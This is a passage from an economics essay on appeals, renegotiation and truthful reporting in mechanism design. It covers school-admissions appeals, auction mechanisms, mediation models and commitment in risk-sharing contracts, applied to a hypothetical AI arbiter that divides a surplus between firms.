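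Participants used their appeals badly. Under Immediate Acceptance with strict appeals, they filed only 166 of the 233 appeals that were certain to succeed and improve their result. They also filed 465 appeals that could not succeed. Under Deferred Acceptance with strict appeals, where no appeal could succeed, they still appealed at 1,083 of 1,845 opportunities.

Disappointment predicted appeals much better than merit did. Participants with no place were 51 percentage points more likely to appeal than those who had their first choice, while a valid priority claim made people only 7 points more likely to pursue a given appeal. Shavell's case for appeals assumed that losing parties often know which rulings are wrong, but here many failed to act on that knowledge even though they could see the priorities. A fee might have stopped some of the hopeless appeals, but also more of the good ones.

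### Appeals in England

Cerrone and colleagues report that English families lodged 14,584 primary and 37,289 secondary school appeals for admissions at the start of the 2024/25 school year. Panels upheld 17.7% of the primary appeals they heard and 19.9% of the secondary ones.

An English panel must uphold an appeal if the school broke its admissions rules and the child would otherwise have got a place. If not, the panel weighs the family's reasons against the harm of admitting another child. This second step relies heavily on judgment. In Sunderland, 39 of 41 secondary appeals succeeded, while in some other areas none did. Panels have less freedom over infant classes, which have a legal limit of 30 pupils per teacher, and only 9.7% of those appeals succeeded. Northern Ireland allows appeals only over misapplied criteria, which is similar to the first step in England.

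Some families know that their rankings affect their appeal rights. On one admissions forum, a contributor advised a parent to rank the selective school they wanted above a safer one, to "be able to appeal" after a rejection. For a family that prefers the selective school, this is advice to rank honestly. The 11-point rise in the experiment does not estimate how appeals affect English rankings, because England banned admissions systems like Immediate Acceptance in 2007.

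The benefits probably go disproportionately to families who are already well placed. Cerrone and colleagues cite a 2002 study that found more appeals in urban, affluent and high-demand areas. They also cite a 2019 Education Policy Institute report that found disadvantaged and minority pupils were less likely to get into a top-choice school through an appeal. Appeals in England are free, but preparing a case still takes time and some knowledge of the rules, so removing the fee is evidently not enough to make access equal.

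### When students can appeal to schools they did not rank

In an apparent contradiction, the earlier paper *Robust stability in matching markets* (Kojima, 2011) showed that students may gain by submitting a false ranking and then claiming a better school, even under Deferred Acceptance.

*Matching and Market Design*, a set of lecture notes by Sun (2019), gives Kojima's example. Two schools, P and Q, have one place each. Uma prefers Q to P, Will prefers P to Q, and Vic wants only P. At P, Uma has the highest priority, then Vic, then Will. At Q, the order is Will, Uma, Vic.

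If everyone is honest, Uma applies to Q, and Vic and Will apply to P. P holds Vic and rejects Will. Will then applies to Q and displaces Uma, who applies to P and displaces Vic. Vic ends up with nothing and has no grounds for complaint, because Uma has higher priority at P.

Now suppose that Vic lists no schools. Uma gets Q and Will gets P in the first round. Vic then claims P, correctly pointing out that he has priority over Will. By staying out of the first round, he made sure that P went to someone with lower priority than him.

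Kojima proved that this trick is impossible only if the schools' priorities are free of a certain kind of cycle. The example has such a cycle, because Uma is ahead of Vic and Vic is ahead of Will at P, but Will is ahead of Uma at Q. If both schools ranked applicants by the same exam score, there would be no cycle and the trick would not work against Deferred Acceptance. If there are cycles, no other strategy-proof system that respects priorities can do better.

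Even without cycles, students who act together may still manipulate the system. Afacan (2010), in *Group Robust Stability in Matching Markets*, found that no system is fully safe from groups that misreport and then rearrange their places. Under some further conditions, Deferred Acceptance becomes safe again if students can't be sure their appeal will succeed.

Kojima's result and that of Cerrone and colleagues differ in whether an appeal has to rest on a claim the student made in the first round. Under the English rule, Vic can appeal to P only if he ranks it. But ranking it sets off the chain of rejections that gives the place to Uma, so his appeal fails.

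This restriction isn't always enough, because the reviewer's standard also matters. Cerrone and colleagues give an example in which schools use a tie-break to choose between students of equal priority, and the reviewer admits students who appeal after losing a tie-break. One student leaves her second choice off her list, though she couldn't have got it anyway. Her omission stops a chain of rejections that would have given her first choice to somebody with higher priority. That place goes instead to a student who is tied with her, so she wins her appeal.

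A reviewer who is lenient at random doesn't create this problem. Under the probabilistic rule, an appeal without a priority claim is equally likely to succeed whoever holds the place, so the student gains nothing by influencing who holds it. When the outcome does depend on who holds the place, the reviewer should use the same priorities as the original assignment, including the same tie-breaks.

### Letting a party test a different input

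Parties may also lie because a false report leads the arbiter's imperfect algorithm to a better answer. Nisan and Ronen (2011) designed an appeal for this problem in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*.

In an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, honest bidding is the best strategy, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price they pay. Suppose a faulty algorithm instead gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest bid. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If they all bid honestly, Bob wins and pays $1 million.

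Alice can do better by bidding $1.5 million, which makes her second and wins her the item for $1 million. Bob, expecting this, might bid $1.4 million to get back into second place. Alice might then go even lower. If she goes too low and bids $0.9 million while Bob bids honestly, Carol is second and gets the item, although Carol values it only half as much as Alice does. No bidder has a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

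Nobody would choose this algorithm, but the same problem is common in auctions of many items at once. Finding the best allocation can take too long, so auctioneers use faster algorithms that sometimes miss it. Nisan and Ronen proved that, under the standard payment rule, essentially all reasonable algorithms of this kind give bidders a reason to lie in some cases.

In their second-chance mechanism, each party submits its values together with an appeal function, a small program that suggests a different input for the algorithm. The mechanism works as follows:

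1. It runs the algorithm on the values that the parties declared.
2. It runs the algorithm again on the input that each appeal function suggests.
3. It compares all the outcomes using the declared values and chooses the one with the highest total.
4. It sets payments so that each honest party's payoff equals this total plus an amount that the party can't influence.

Alice can now declare her true value of $2 million and attach an appeal, in effect requesting a second run of the algorithm with her bid at $1.5 million. The first run gives the item to Bob, for a total value of $1.7 million. The second gives it to Alice, for a total of $2 million, so the mechanism chooses the second outcome. Under the payment rule, Alice gains the difference of $0.3 million.

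Suppose Alice had lied and declared $1.5 million instead. The first run would give her the item, but Bob could attach an appeal that produces an outcome where he wins. The mechanism would compare Bob's $1.7 million with her declared $1.5 million and give him the item. Alice would lose the $0.3 million she could have gained by being honest.

The same method helps when a party isn't sure whether a lie would work. Suppose a bidder values two items at $3 million together but only $1 million each, and has noticed that the algorithm often finds a better allocation when the bidder claims to have no interest in a single item. If the best allocation gives the bidder one item, this lie backfires. With an appeal function, the bidder can declare its true values and have the mechanism try the false ones as well. The mechanism uses the result from the false values only if it is better than the result from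 the true ones.

Nisan and Ronen prove that if all the parties are honest, the outcome is at least as good as the one the algorithm would have found alone. They also prove a limited result about incentives for a party that has studied the algorithm and knows of situations in which a lie would help. The party can write an appeal that tries those lies. If the time limit for appeals is long enough, being honest and submitting this appeal serves the party at least as well as any lie it knows about.

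This guarantee is weaker than being strategy-proof, because a better lie may exist that the party hasn't found. The proof also assumes that each party thinks only about the algorithm and not about the other parties' appeals. A party that could predict those appeals might lie to make them work better. Nisan and Ronen looked for natural limits on computing power under which honesty would be an equilibrium and didn't find any. They also stressed that nobody had yet tested the mechanism.

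### From school places to a fixed sum

In a computed bargain, parties can lie either to help the algorithm or to get a larger share. A second-chance appeal deals well with the first motive. Suppose the AI arbiter also chooses the work schedule for a project shared by two firms, A and B, and finds one worth 100. A suspects that the scheduling program would find a better schedule if it were told that A's crane was unavailable on Mondays. A can report the crane's true availability and submit the false version as an appeal. If the false version produces a schedule worth 110 on the true facts, the arbiter adopts that schedule, and each firm gains 5 under equal division.

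But A could also gain 5 by overstating its outside option by 10. Testing other inputs doesn't discourage this lie, because A isn't trying to improve the outcome. Nisan and Ronen's payments would discourage it by making each firm's payoff rise one for one with the surplus. But in the basic example, that would mean giving each firm the full surplus of 70, when only 70 is available in total. The arbiter would have to recover the shortfall through fixed charges, and some firms would rather walk away than pay them.

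The school results are also hard to transfer to dividing a fixed sum of money. When Rosa wins her appeal, Y adds a seat and Tess keeps her place. When B wins 10 units on appeal, A loses 10. An appeal that protects B from losing money by being honest therefore exposes A to a loss, and A may change its own report in response. The gain in the first assignment came from matching students with schools they liked better. Dividing a fixed sum offers no similar gain, because both firms want the same units.

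School priorities are also public facts that a student's ranking can't change. But B's claim to a larger share rests on its outside option, which B itself reports, so B can create the grounds for its own appeal.

### Revising a report after seeing the award

Letting parties submit new figures on appeal would be especially risky, because they can learn from the first award. Suppose B's true outside option is 10, but nobody can check B's claim. A is honest, and B thinks A's outside option is equally likely to be 20 or 60. As before, if B claims too much, no surplus remains and B gets only 10.

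| B's claim | B's share if A's option is 20 | B's share if A's option is 60 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (the truth) | 45 | 25 | 35 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| 80 | 80 | 10 (no deal) | 45 |
| 10, then revised on appeal | 80 | 40 | 60 |

Without an appeal, B's best claim is 40. That is still a large exaggeration, but the risk of losing the deal keeps B from claiming 80. If B can revise its figure on appeal, it first reports 10. B can then infer A's outside option from the award, since an award of 45 means it is 20 and an award of 25 means it is 60. B then appeals with the highest claim that leaves the deal intact. Like Vic, B gains by saying little until the others have committed.

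The tribunal has to stop B from either raising or lowering its figure on appeal, unless B has new evidence that it couldn't have produced earlier. If the tribunal barred only increases, B could claim 80 at the first hearing. If the arbiter then found no surplus, B would appeal, say that it had made a mistake and lower its claim to 40. Its average would again be 60. Even a ban on changes in both directions can't stop the two firms from negotiating their own deal after the arbiter finds no surplus.

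### Claims made only to preserve an appeal

If parties are instead held to their first reports, B can appeal only over a figure that it gave the arbiter. B then has to claim a high figure at the first hearing so that it can appeal over it later.

In the earlier example, B's rival job would pay 30 and cost 20, so B's true outside option is 10. B knows that the arbiter will subtract the cost, so B would gain nothing by claiming 30 if the ruling were final. With an appeal available, B claims 30 anyway and argues that the cost shouldn't count. The arbiter rejects this argument and gives B 45, the same amount B would have received for an honest report, but B can now appeal.

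Under the full rehearing described earlier, B had a 20% chance of winning another 10 units even if the original bargain was fair to B, and A would give up 7 units to avoid the appeal. B can therefore gain 7 units by making a claim it never expected the arbiter to accept.

The parent on the admissions forum was in a similar position, but could keep an appeal open by truthfully ranking a preferred school higher, while B has to misstate its outside option. The same restriction that protects honest rankings in school admissions can therefore encourage false reports in a bargain.

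A small appeal bond would help. If B had to post a bond of 2 and lose it when the appeal failed, it would expect to forfeit 1.6, more than the 1 unit it could otherwise expect to gain by appealing. A could then ignore the threat of an appeal, and B would have no reason to make the claim. The clear-error standard would also help.

The tribunal can also remove the need to misstate the figure. Borrowing from Nisan and Ronen, it could ask each party for its honest estimate and a separate list of the points it wants to reserve for appeal. B would report 10 and note that the figure would be 30 if the cost of the rival job didn't count. The arbiter would compute the bargain from the 10, and B could still raise the point on appeal. B might list weak points to gain leverage, so the bond would still be necessary. But an honest party with an arguable point would no longer have to exaggerate to protect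 it, and the tribunal could treat a false estimate as misconduct without punishing anyone for preserving an argument.

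## What an arbiter can achieve when parties may renegotiate or refuse

Two rights limit what an arbiter can achieve, even when nobody can appeal. The parties can renegotiate the settlement if both agree, and in some arrangements either party can veto it and take its outside option. Economists have proved theorems about what a designer can achieve when parties have these rights. The theorems don't cover appeals, but a right to appeal sometimes has the same effect as one of these rights.

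An appeal acts like renegotiation when the parties settle it, at a price that depends on what each would lose by fighting it. It acts like a veto when one party can use it to stop the deal, which happens if the project can't survive a stay or if the reviewer can only annul the award, sending both parties back to their outside options. If the parties must perform at once and the reviewer can only adjust the payments, neither party can use an appeal to escape the deal.

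A right to walk away may also belong to only one side, or last longer for one side than the other. Compte and Jehiel (2007) point out in *On Quitting Rights in Mechanism Design* that nobody has to sign a contract, but that most labour contracts also let the employee leave afterwards, while employers are less free to replace the employee.

### A penalty that the parties bargain away

Suppose everybody knows that A's outside option is 20, and B's is either 10 or 30. Both firms know which, but the arbiter doesn't. It wants to divide the surplus equally, so A should get 55 if B's option is 10 and 45 if it is 30. The arbiter asks both firms and applies their answer if they agree. If they disagree, it knows that one of them lied but not which, so it cancels the project to punish both.

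Suppose B's option is really worth 10 and B claims 30. If the cancellation stands, B gets 10 instead of 45, so B has no reason to lie. But cancelling the project wastes 70, and the firms can ignore the ruling and do the project anyway under a new contract. A would accept any share above 20, so B could end up with almost 80. B therefore gains by lying if it expects to get more than half of the surplus in the new negotiation.

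A different punishment wouldn't help. Let *x* be what the ruling gives A, before any renegotiation, when A says 10 and B says 30.

- If the truth is 10, B is lying. A can refuse any new deal that gives it less than *x*, but a tough B may keep everything above *x*. To be sure of deterring B, the arbiter must set *x* to at least 55.
- If the truth is 30, A is lying, and it can keep *x* by refusing to renegotiate. To deter A, the arbiter must set *x* to at most 45.

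No value of *x* does both, so the arbiter can't guarantee equal division even though both firms know all the facts.

Neeman and Pavlov (2013), in *Ex post renegotiation-proof mechanism design*, prove a general version of this result. They call a rule renegotiation-proof if the parties never both want to change the result of honest reports, and no party can gain by lying and then renegotiating, however the renegotiation goes. An allocation is efficient if the decision creates the most total value and the payments between the parties add up to zero (budget balance).

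The theorem uses a class of payments named after the economist Theodore Groves. Let *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ be the two parties' circumstances, *d* the efficient decision given their reports, and *v*₂ the second party's value for that decision. A Groves rule pays the first party

*t*₁ = *v*₂(*d*, *θ*₂) + *H*₁(*θ*₂),

where *H*₁ is any amount that the first party's report can't affect. The second party's payment has the same form. Each party's payoff then rises one for one with the total value, as in Nisan and Ronen's mechanism. Neeman and Pavlov prove that with two fully informed parties, every budget-balanced Groves allocation is renegotiation-proof. If every combination of the two parties' possible circumstances can occur, no other allocation is.

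Their simplest example shows how restrictive this is. A seller values an item at 1, and a buyer values it at either 0 or 2. Equal division would set the price at 1.5, but a buyer who values the item at 2 could claim to value it at 0 to prevent the sale, then offer the seller 1.1. If the price were 0.5, a buyer who values the item at 0 could claim to value it at 2, buy it and sell it back for up to 1. Only a price of 1 removes both incentives to lie, and it gives the buyer the whole gain.

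In the 100-unit example, a budget-balanced Groves rule makes each firm's total payoff depend only on its own outside option. If the project is always worth doing, the payoffs must add up to 100, so neither can vary. The arbiter can impose a fixed split, such as 55 and 45, but can't adjust it to the outside options.

If the project is only sometimes worth doing, there may be no renegotiation-proof rule. Suppose A's option is worth 20 or 60, B's is worth 10 or 50, and all four combinations are possible. The firms can obtain 100 together in three of the combinations, but if their options are worth 60 and 50, they do better apart, with 110. The totals for (20, 10) and (60, 50) add up to 210, while the totals for (20, 50) and (60, 10) add up to 200. These sums would be equal if each firm's payoff depended only on its own option.

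The theorem is demanding because it requires a rule to withstand every way the renegotiation might go. If the firms were known to always split the gains equally, the arbiter could cancel the project and let them reach 55 and 45 themselves, although they would then have little need for an arbiter. If the arbiter's only goal is for worthwhile projects to go ahead, and renegotiation never fails, any rule will work. Neeman and Pavlov also note that renegotiation has less effect when the opportunity to trade soon disappears. For example, if the project must start on Monday, cancelling it on Sunday night is a real punishment because the firms have little time to renegotiate.

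### A third party to collect the penalty

Neeman and Pavlov find that every efficient allocation can be renegotiation-proof when there are three or more parties, all fully informed. The arbiter asks two of the parties for the facts. If their answers conflict, both pay a large penalty to the third.

Two firms can't deter lying on their own, because any money one of them pays goes to the other, and a penalty that destroys value gives them a reason to renegotiate. A third party, C, has no reason to give the money back. Suppose the arbiter responds to conflicting answers by cancelling the project and making A and B each pay C 36. If B's option is 10 and B lies, it can get at most 80 − 36 = 44 by reviving the project, less than the 45 it would get by being honest. A can get at most 90 − 36 = 54 by lying, compared with 55 by being honest.

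C doesn't need to know anything about the project, so two firms could bring in an outsider just to collect penalties. But C profits from disagreement and could pay A to cause it. If A contradicts B's honest answer, and the firms then revive the project and split its surplus equally, A ends up with 55 − 36 = 19. A secret payment of 40 from C would raise this to 59 and leave C with 32. Neeman and Pavlov cite work showing that such collusion isn't always a problem. Still, the arbiter's operator would be an especially poor choice for C, since it could create the disagreement itself.

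The penalty also depends on the firms knowing exactly the same facts. If A misjudges what B's rival client would pay, the two firms lose 72 even though neither has lied. The scheme is therefore better suited to facts that both firms observed, such as whether a delivery arrived, than to estimates of each other's alternatives.

### When each party knows only its own circumstances

Neeman and Pavlov's results are less restrictive when each party's private information is unrelated to the other's. Each party's payments then have to match Groves payments only on average over what the other party might report. Such rules with a balanced budget always exist, and they are all renegotiation-proof. But they may give a party less than its outside option, so they can fail if the parties are free to refuse.

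Other rules may also work if the parties remain unsure about each other after the ruling. Suppose a buyer values an item at 0 or 3, the seller values it at 1 or 2, and each value is equally likely. The arbiter asks only the buyer, and sets a price of 1.6 if the buyer says 3. A buyer who values the item at 3 gains 1.4 by being honest. If this buyer said 0 and then learned the seller's value, it could offer just enough for the seller to accept and gain 2 or 1, an average of 1.5, so it would do better by lying.

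But if the seller's value stays secret, the buyer can offer 2 and gain 1, or offer 1 and have a half chance of gaining 2. Its expected gain is only 1 either way, so it does better by being honest. If an arbiter publishes the parties' outside options with its award, its arithmetic is easy to check, but a party that lied also learns how far it can push the other side.

When three or more parties have correlated private information and the correlation meets a technical condition, every efficient allocation can again be renegotiation-proof. The arbiter can then judge each report by how well it fits the others. Suppose three firms bid for the same kinds of work. If two of them report a weak market, the third firm's claim that it has a lucrative alternative job is less plausible.

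### Private outside options and a right to refuse

In *Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design*, Compte and Jehiel (2009) study parties who bargain over a sum of known size, with no money added from outside. Each party privately knows its own outside option and can veto the result, so it always gets at least the value of that option. Compte and Jehiel prove that if private information is dispersed, some worthwhile deals must fail, however the outside options are correlated.

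The 100-unit project shows why. Suppose these four cases are equally likely, and each firm knows only its own option.

| A's option | B's option | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 70 |
| 80 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 70 | 10 |
| 80 | 70 | None |

Suppose the arbiter tries to complete all three worthwhile deals. If B's option is 10, B can claim that it is 70. When A's option is 20, the arbiter must then give B at least 70, because a firm whose option really was 70 would veto anything less. When A's option is 80, there is no deal and B gets 10. Lying therefore brings B an average of at least 40. If B is honest and A's option is 80, B can get at most 20, because A would veto any share below 80. Honesty therefore brings B as much as lying on average only if B gets at least 60 when both options are low.

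The same reasoning applies to A. If its option is 20, claiming 80 brings it at least 80 when B's option is low and 20 when B's option is 70, an average of at least 50. If A is honest and B's option is 70, A can get at most 30, so A must get at least 70 when both options are low. In that case the firms together need 130 to make honesty worthwhile, but the project yields only 100.

When the parties' private information is correlated, an arbiter can often discourage lies by fining a party whose report fits badly with the other's. Here, though, a party could veto any fine that left it with less than its outside option, and the arbiter has no outside money to reward honesty instead. A strong enough correlation can still save every deal when each firm has only two possible options. In this example, each of the two cases with a surplus of 10 would have to be at least two and a half times as likely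 as the case with a surplus of 70. Compte and Jehiel's theorem shows that correlation cannot save every deal when private information is dispersed.

The arbiter can restore honesty by refusing some of the less valuable deals. With the four cases equally likely, it is enough to refuse three in ten of the deals with a surplus of 10 and to give A 55 and B 45 when both options are low. The refusals reduce the firms' expected surplus by 1.5 units, from 22.5 to 21.

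But the firms must not be able to undo a refusal. Both would gain from reviving a deal with a surplus of 10, and if they could always do so, they would again benefit from exaggerating. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) notes that parties who expect to renegotiate inefficient outcomes may not agree to such a procedure.

An appeal could also undo a deliberate refusal, because a reviewer who looks at one case alone cannot tell it from a mistaken finding of no surplus. The arbiter would have to announce its refusal rate in advance and record the random draw, so that the reviewer could check the draw instead of judging whether the deal was worthwhile.

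### Claims that an arbiter can partly check

Evidence can make lying riskier, but a decision-maker that can't commit to its own rules will struggle to use it. In *Renegotiation-proof mechanism design with imperfect type verification*, Silva (2019) considers a government that wants to pay hurricane victims in proportion to their damage. Each victim wants as much money as possible, and only the victim knows how much they lost. The government can audit claims, but audits are imperfect.

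If the government could commit, it would offer a choice between a modest fixed payment and riskier contracts that pay more if an audit finds severe damage and less if it doesn't. Victims with more damage would choose riskier contracts because they are more confident that the audit will find it. But if only victims who lost 100 chose the riskiest contract, the government would know their loss from that choice, even when the audit failed to confirm it, and would want to raise their payment to 100. No victim would object to the increase, so victims who lost less would expect it and choose the same contract.

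In Silva's best renegotiation-proof scheme, victims below a certain level of damage still report honestly, but everyone above it makes the same claim. The government can't tell from that claim how much each of them lost, so the audit result affects what it pays. Suppose half of this group, who choose the riskiest contract, lost 100 and half lost 60, and audits find severe damage in 90% of the first half and 30% of the second. The average loss is then 90 among those whose claim is confirmed and 65 among the rest. If the government pays those amounts, it has no reason to raise either.

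This result applies only when the payer wants to be generous to deserving claimants. It does not apply when an AI arbiter divides money between two firms, because one firm would refuse to raise the other's share. It fits better when the operator runs a fund to compensate parties harmed by software bugs. The fund could audit claims and still be unable to tell the largest losses from other large ones.

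### A mediator without the power to enforce

Private information and vetoes limit what an arbiter can achieve, and binding power would not necessarily solve the problem. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) compares an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement with a mediator who can only recommend one. The paper is about international conflict, but its model requires only two sides that can fight and some loss from fighting. In the model, the mediator prevents exactly as many fights as the arbitrator.

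Suppose two sides dispute 100 units, and a fight destroys 20. If they are equally strong, each gets 40. If one is strong and the other weak, the strong side gets 60 and the weak side 20. Each side has a 40% chance of being strong and knows only its own strength. An equal split can't always prevent a fight, because it gives a strong side 50, and that side expects 52 from fighting. The model's formulas give the following best procedures.

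| Reported strengths | Arbitrator | Mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 50 each | 50 each |
| One strong | 57.5 for the strong side | 60 for the strong side in 75% of cases, otherwise 50 |
| Both strong | 50 each in 37.5% of cases, otherwise a fight | 50 each in 37.5% of cases, otherwise a fight |

Both procedures must let some disputes between two strong sides end in a fight, because otherwise weak sides would claim to be strong. Under each procedure, 10% of all disputes end in a fight.

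If the mediator simply recommended 57.5, a strong side would realise that its opponent was weak, reject the offer and fight for 60. The mediator therefore usually offers a strong side facing a weak one 60, which it has no reason to reject, and sometimes offers it 50, the same offer it makes when both sides are strong. A strong side offered 50 knows only that its opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong. Fighting would bring 60 against a weak opponent or 40 against a strong one, an average of 50, so it accepts. The strong side's average share against a weak opponent is still 57.5.

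The power to bind the parties adds nothing here, which weakens the case for finality. But the result holds only if the mediator can keep the reports confidential and can commit to walking away when both sides claim to be strong. If the two sides told each other their strengths, the best comparable procedure would end in a fight about 13% of the time. Hörner and colleagues also find that if neither a mediator nor an arbitrator can commit to walking away, the power to enforce becomes a disadvantage, and the parties would not agree to arbitration.

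An AI arbiter could follow a fixed rule for walking away more reliably than a human mediator who wants a deal. Confidentiality would be harder to maintain if the parties could appeal. A strong side that received 50 would want to know why, and a reviewer who explained that the opponent was weak would remove the uncertainty that made 50 acceptable. Weak sides would also have more reason to lie about their strength, because they would expect a reviewer to reveal it.

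Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested a version of this procedure. In one condition, paired participants sent each other messages about their strength. In another, they sent the messages to a computer that followed the best mediation procedure, which the experimenters had announced. Participants were more honest with the computer, as the theory predicts, but they did not reach peaceful settlements more often.

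This is partly because the procedure leaves no room for error. In the example above, a strong side that receives an offer of 50 is indifferent between accepting and fighting. If even a few weak sides claim to be strong, its opponent is more likely to be weak than strong, and fighting becomes the better choice. Casella and colleagues found that participants' mistakes reduced their own payoffs only slightly but caused many more conflicts. To allow for mistakes, an arbiter could offer strong sides slightly more than the minimum, but that would give weak sides more reason to exaggerate and require more refusals.

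### A contract that answers offers at random

Parties might try to avoid all this by promising never to renegotiate, but courts generally won't enforce such promises. In a 1919 New York case, Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote, "Those who make a contract, may unmake it." *Self-Revealing Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026) proposes a contract that allows renegotiation but makes it unprofitable.

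In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, an employer can't observe how hard a worker tries, so the employer pays a bonus for good results. The worker dislikes risk, so bonus pay costs the employer more than a fixed salary that the worker values equally. Once the work is done but before anyone knows the result, both sides would gain by replacing the bonus with a fixed salary, but a worker who expects this has no reason to try hard.

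The new contract works as follows:

1. The contract sets the bonus pay as the default, and the worker chooses how hard to work.
2. The employer may offer new terms.
3. Before answering, the worker privately tells the contract whether the employer has made an offer.
4. If the worker reports an offer, the contract tosses a fair coin and tells only the worker the result. One side of the coin improves the original terms, and the other worsens them by the same amount, measured in the worker's utility.
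5. The worker accepts or rejects the employer's offer. If the worker accepts, the new terms replace the old contract, and the report and coin toss stay secret.
6. If the worker rejects the offer, the original contract applies as the coin has changed it. The contract then reveals the report and the coin toss, so a court can check the payment.

Suppose a fixed salary that gives the worker utility *u* costs the employer *u*²/100, and bonus pay with the same average utility costs 10 more.

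| Terms | Worker's utility | Cost as fixed salary | Cost as bonus pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worsened by the coin | 50 | 25 | 35 |
| Original | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| Improved by the coin | 150 | 225 | 235 |

Under an ordinary contract, the employer would offer a fixed salary of just over 100 and save almost 10. Under the new contract, the worker accepts that offer only if the coin has worsened the original terms, so the employer pays either about 100 or 235. The cheapest offer the worker might accept is a fixed salary just above 25. The worker accepts it half the time and otherwise collects the improved bonus terms, so the employer pays 130 on average, which is more than the 110 it would pay if it made no offer.

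The coin toss therefore never happens if both sides act rationally. Attar and colleagues prove that the worker then tries hard, as if the parties could rule out renegotiation. Adjusting the terms slightly to break ties makes this the only equilibrium outcome.

The coin toss must stay secret, because an employer who saw the result could tailor its offer to the worker's new position. An earlier version of the work, *Mediated Renegotiation* (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2025), relied on the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a party's ability to seek advice before signing new terms, to give the worker time to consult the contract. The later version argues that the employer can't take this opportunity away, because changing the original contract requires the worker's consent.

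The parties don't need a trusted mediator. Attar and colleagues provide code for a blockchain version with a public coin toss. The worker can choose between two reports, one that wins on heads and one that wins on tails, and submits the encrypted choice. The employer sees the result of the toss but doesn't know whether it favours the worker. The worker reveals the choice only if the original contract takes effect.

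### Whether an AI arbiter could use it

An AI arbiter could easily take private reports, toss a coin and seal the record. The other assumptions are harder to meet.

The punishment works because the worker dislikes risk, so improving the terms costs the employer more than worsening them saves. Firms that value money unit for unit don't have this asymmetry. Suppose fixed salaries that gave the worker utilities of 50, 100 and 150 cost exactly 50, 100 and 150, and bonus pay still cost 10 more. The employer could offer just over 50 and would then pay either about 50 or 160, an average of 105, which is less than the original 110. In the 100-unit example, where both firms value money this way, the same coin toss would not stop them from renegotiating.

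The basic contract also assumes that a new agreement replaces the old one. The employer could instead offer an add-on that turns the bonus into a fixed salary only if the original contract pays its default amount. The worker would then report no offer, collect the default pay and accept the add-on. Attar and colleagues describe a modified contract that can resist this by hiding the worker's report when the result is bad. Two firms could make similar side agreements based on an arbiter's award, and the arbiter might never see them.

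Secrecy may also fail because a worker who submits an encrypted report can presumably choose to show the employer what it says. The employer could then offer a good fixed salary only to a worker who proves that the report was "no offer", and both would gain. An AI arbiter could prevent this by keeping the report and giving the worker no proof of its contents, but the parties would then have to trust the arbiter's operator, which the blockchain version was meant to avoid.

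In the model, only the worker has private information, but in most computed bargains each firm knows things the other doesn't. Attar and colleagues see no specific obstacle to extending their approach to parties who start with private information, but leave a full analysis for later work.

Even a version that met all these conditions would not stop an appeal, because a reviewer can change the award without asking the party that holds the secret coin. It could also block renegotiation that the firms need. If the arbiter wrongly found no surplus, either firm could propose a new deal worth 70 more to them jointly, but a contract that punishes such offers would discourage both from making one. The firms would have to exempt refusals based on error, and the arbiter would again have to distinguish those from its deliberate refusals.

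## Agreements made before the facts are known

The bargains discussed so far involved facts that already existed, even if only one party knew them. Parties can also bargain over facts that nobody knows yet. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a fire policy agreed while the house is standing, but not from one agreed after it has burned down. Such a deal is valuable to both parties because it stays binding once the facts are known.

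Suppose A and B are competing for a prize of 100. Each has an even chance of winning, and the loser gets nothing. Both dislike risk, so assume each values an amount of money at its square root. Without a deal, each has an expected utility of ½√100 + ½√0 = 5, the same as from a guaranteed 25. If they agree beforehand to share the prize equally, each gets 50, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07. The deal creates no money, but it benefits each party as much as raising a guaranteed payment from 25 to 50.

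If the winner can reopen the deal after seeing the result, it always will, because it prefers 100 to 50. The other party then gets nothing, and each party's expected payoff returns to 5, so the deal has no value when they make it. If reopening succeeds only some of the time, the deal keeps part of its value.

| Chance that the winner escapes the deal | Expected utility for each party | Equivalent guaranteed amount |
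|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.07 | 50 |
| 10% | 6.86 | 47 |
| 30% | 6.45 | 42 |
| 100% | 5.00 | 25 |

A field experiment suggests that people anticipate that winners may leave a sharing agreement, and that fewer join as a result. Barr (2003), in *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information*, offered people in Zimbabwean villages a choice of gambles and, in 20 of the villages, let them form groups that would share all winnings equally. When the groups were binding, 31% of people stayed out. When members could leave secretly after seeing their own result, 59% stayed out. Of the 32 winners who had joined, seven left, and no losers did. The right to leave therefore reduced sharing more by discouraging people from joining than by letting members leave.

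In other villages, members could leave only by raising a hand in front of everyone. Only one of 34 winners did so, yet about two-thirds of people stayed out. Barr suggests that those who stayed out may have feared being tempted and shamed, or getting into a conflict. Members could leave without giving a reason, which is a stronger right than an appeal. But the published version, Barr and Genicot's *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (2008), has the same main finding, that there was less sharing when outside commitment was weaker.

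### Bad luck and original mistakes

Suppose A wins the prize and doesn't want to hand over 50. A might argue that events have made the deal a bad one, or that it misunderstood the deal when it signed. A misunderstanding can justify reopening the deal, because a confused party never properly accepted the risk, but bad luck can't, because it is the risk the deal covered. However, A would ask for the same 50 units at the same moment in either case, and it has an incentive to describe bad luck as a misunderstanding.

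Contract law makes a similar distinction. *Chapter 3* of the model contract rules from UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental organisation, lets a party escape a contract for a serious mistake only if the mistake concerned facts or law that existed at signing. A wrong forecast of prices or exchange rates doesn't qualify.

UNIDROIT's *Chapter 6* covers changed circumstances, which it calls hardship. A party can ask to renegotiate if later events fundamentally upset the balance of the contract, unless it could reasonably have allowed for those events or had accepted their risk. For example, an insurer that covers ships against war can't demand a higher premium when war breaks out in three countries at once. Asking to renegotiate doesn't entitle a party to stop performing, so it is of little use as a way to delay.

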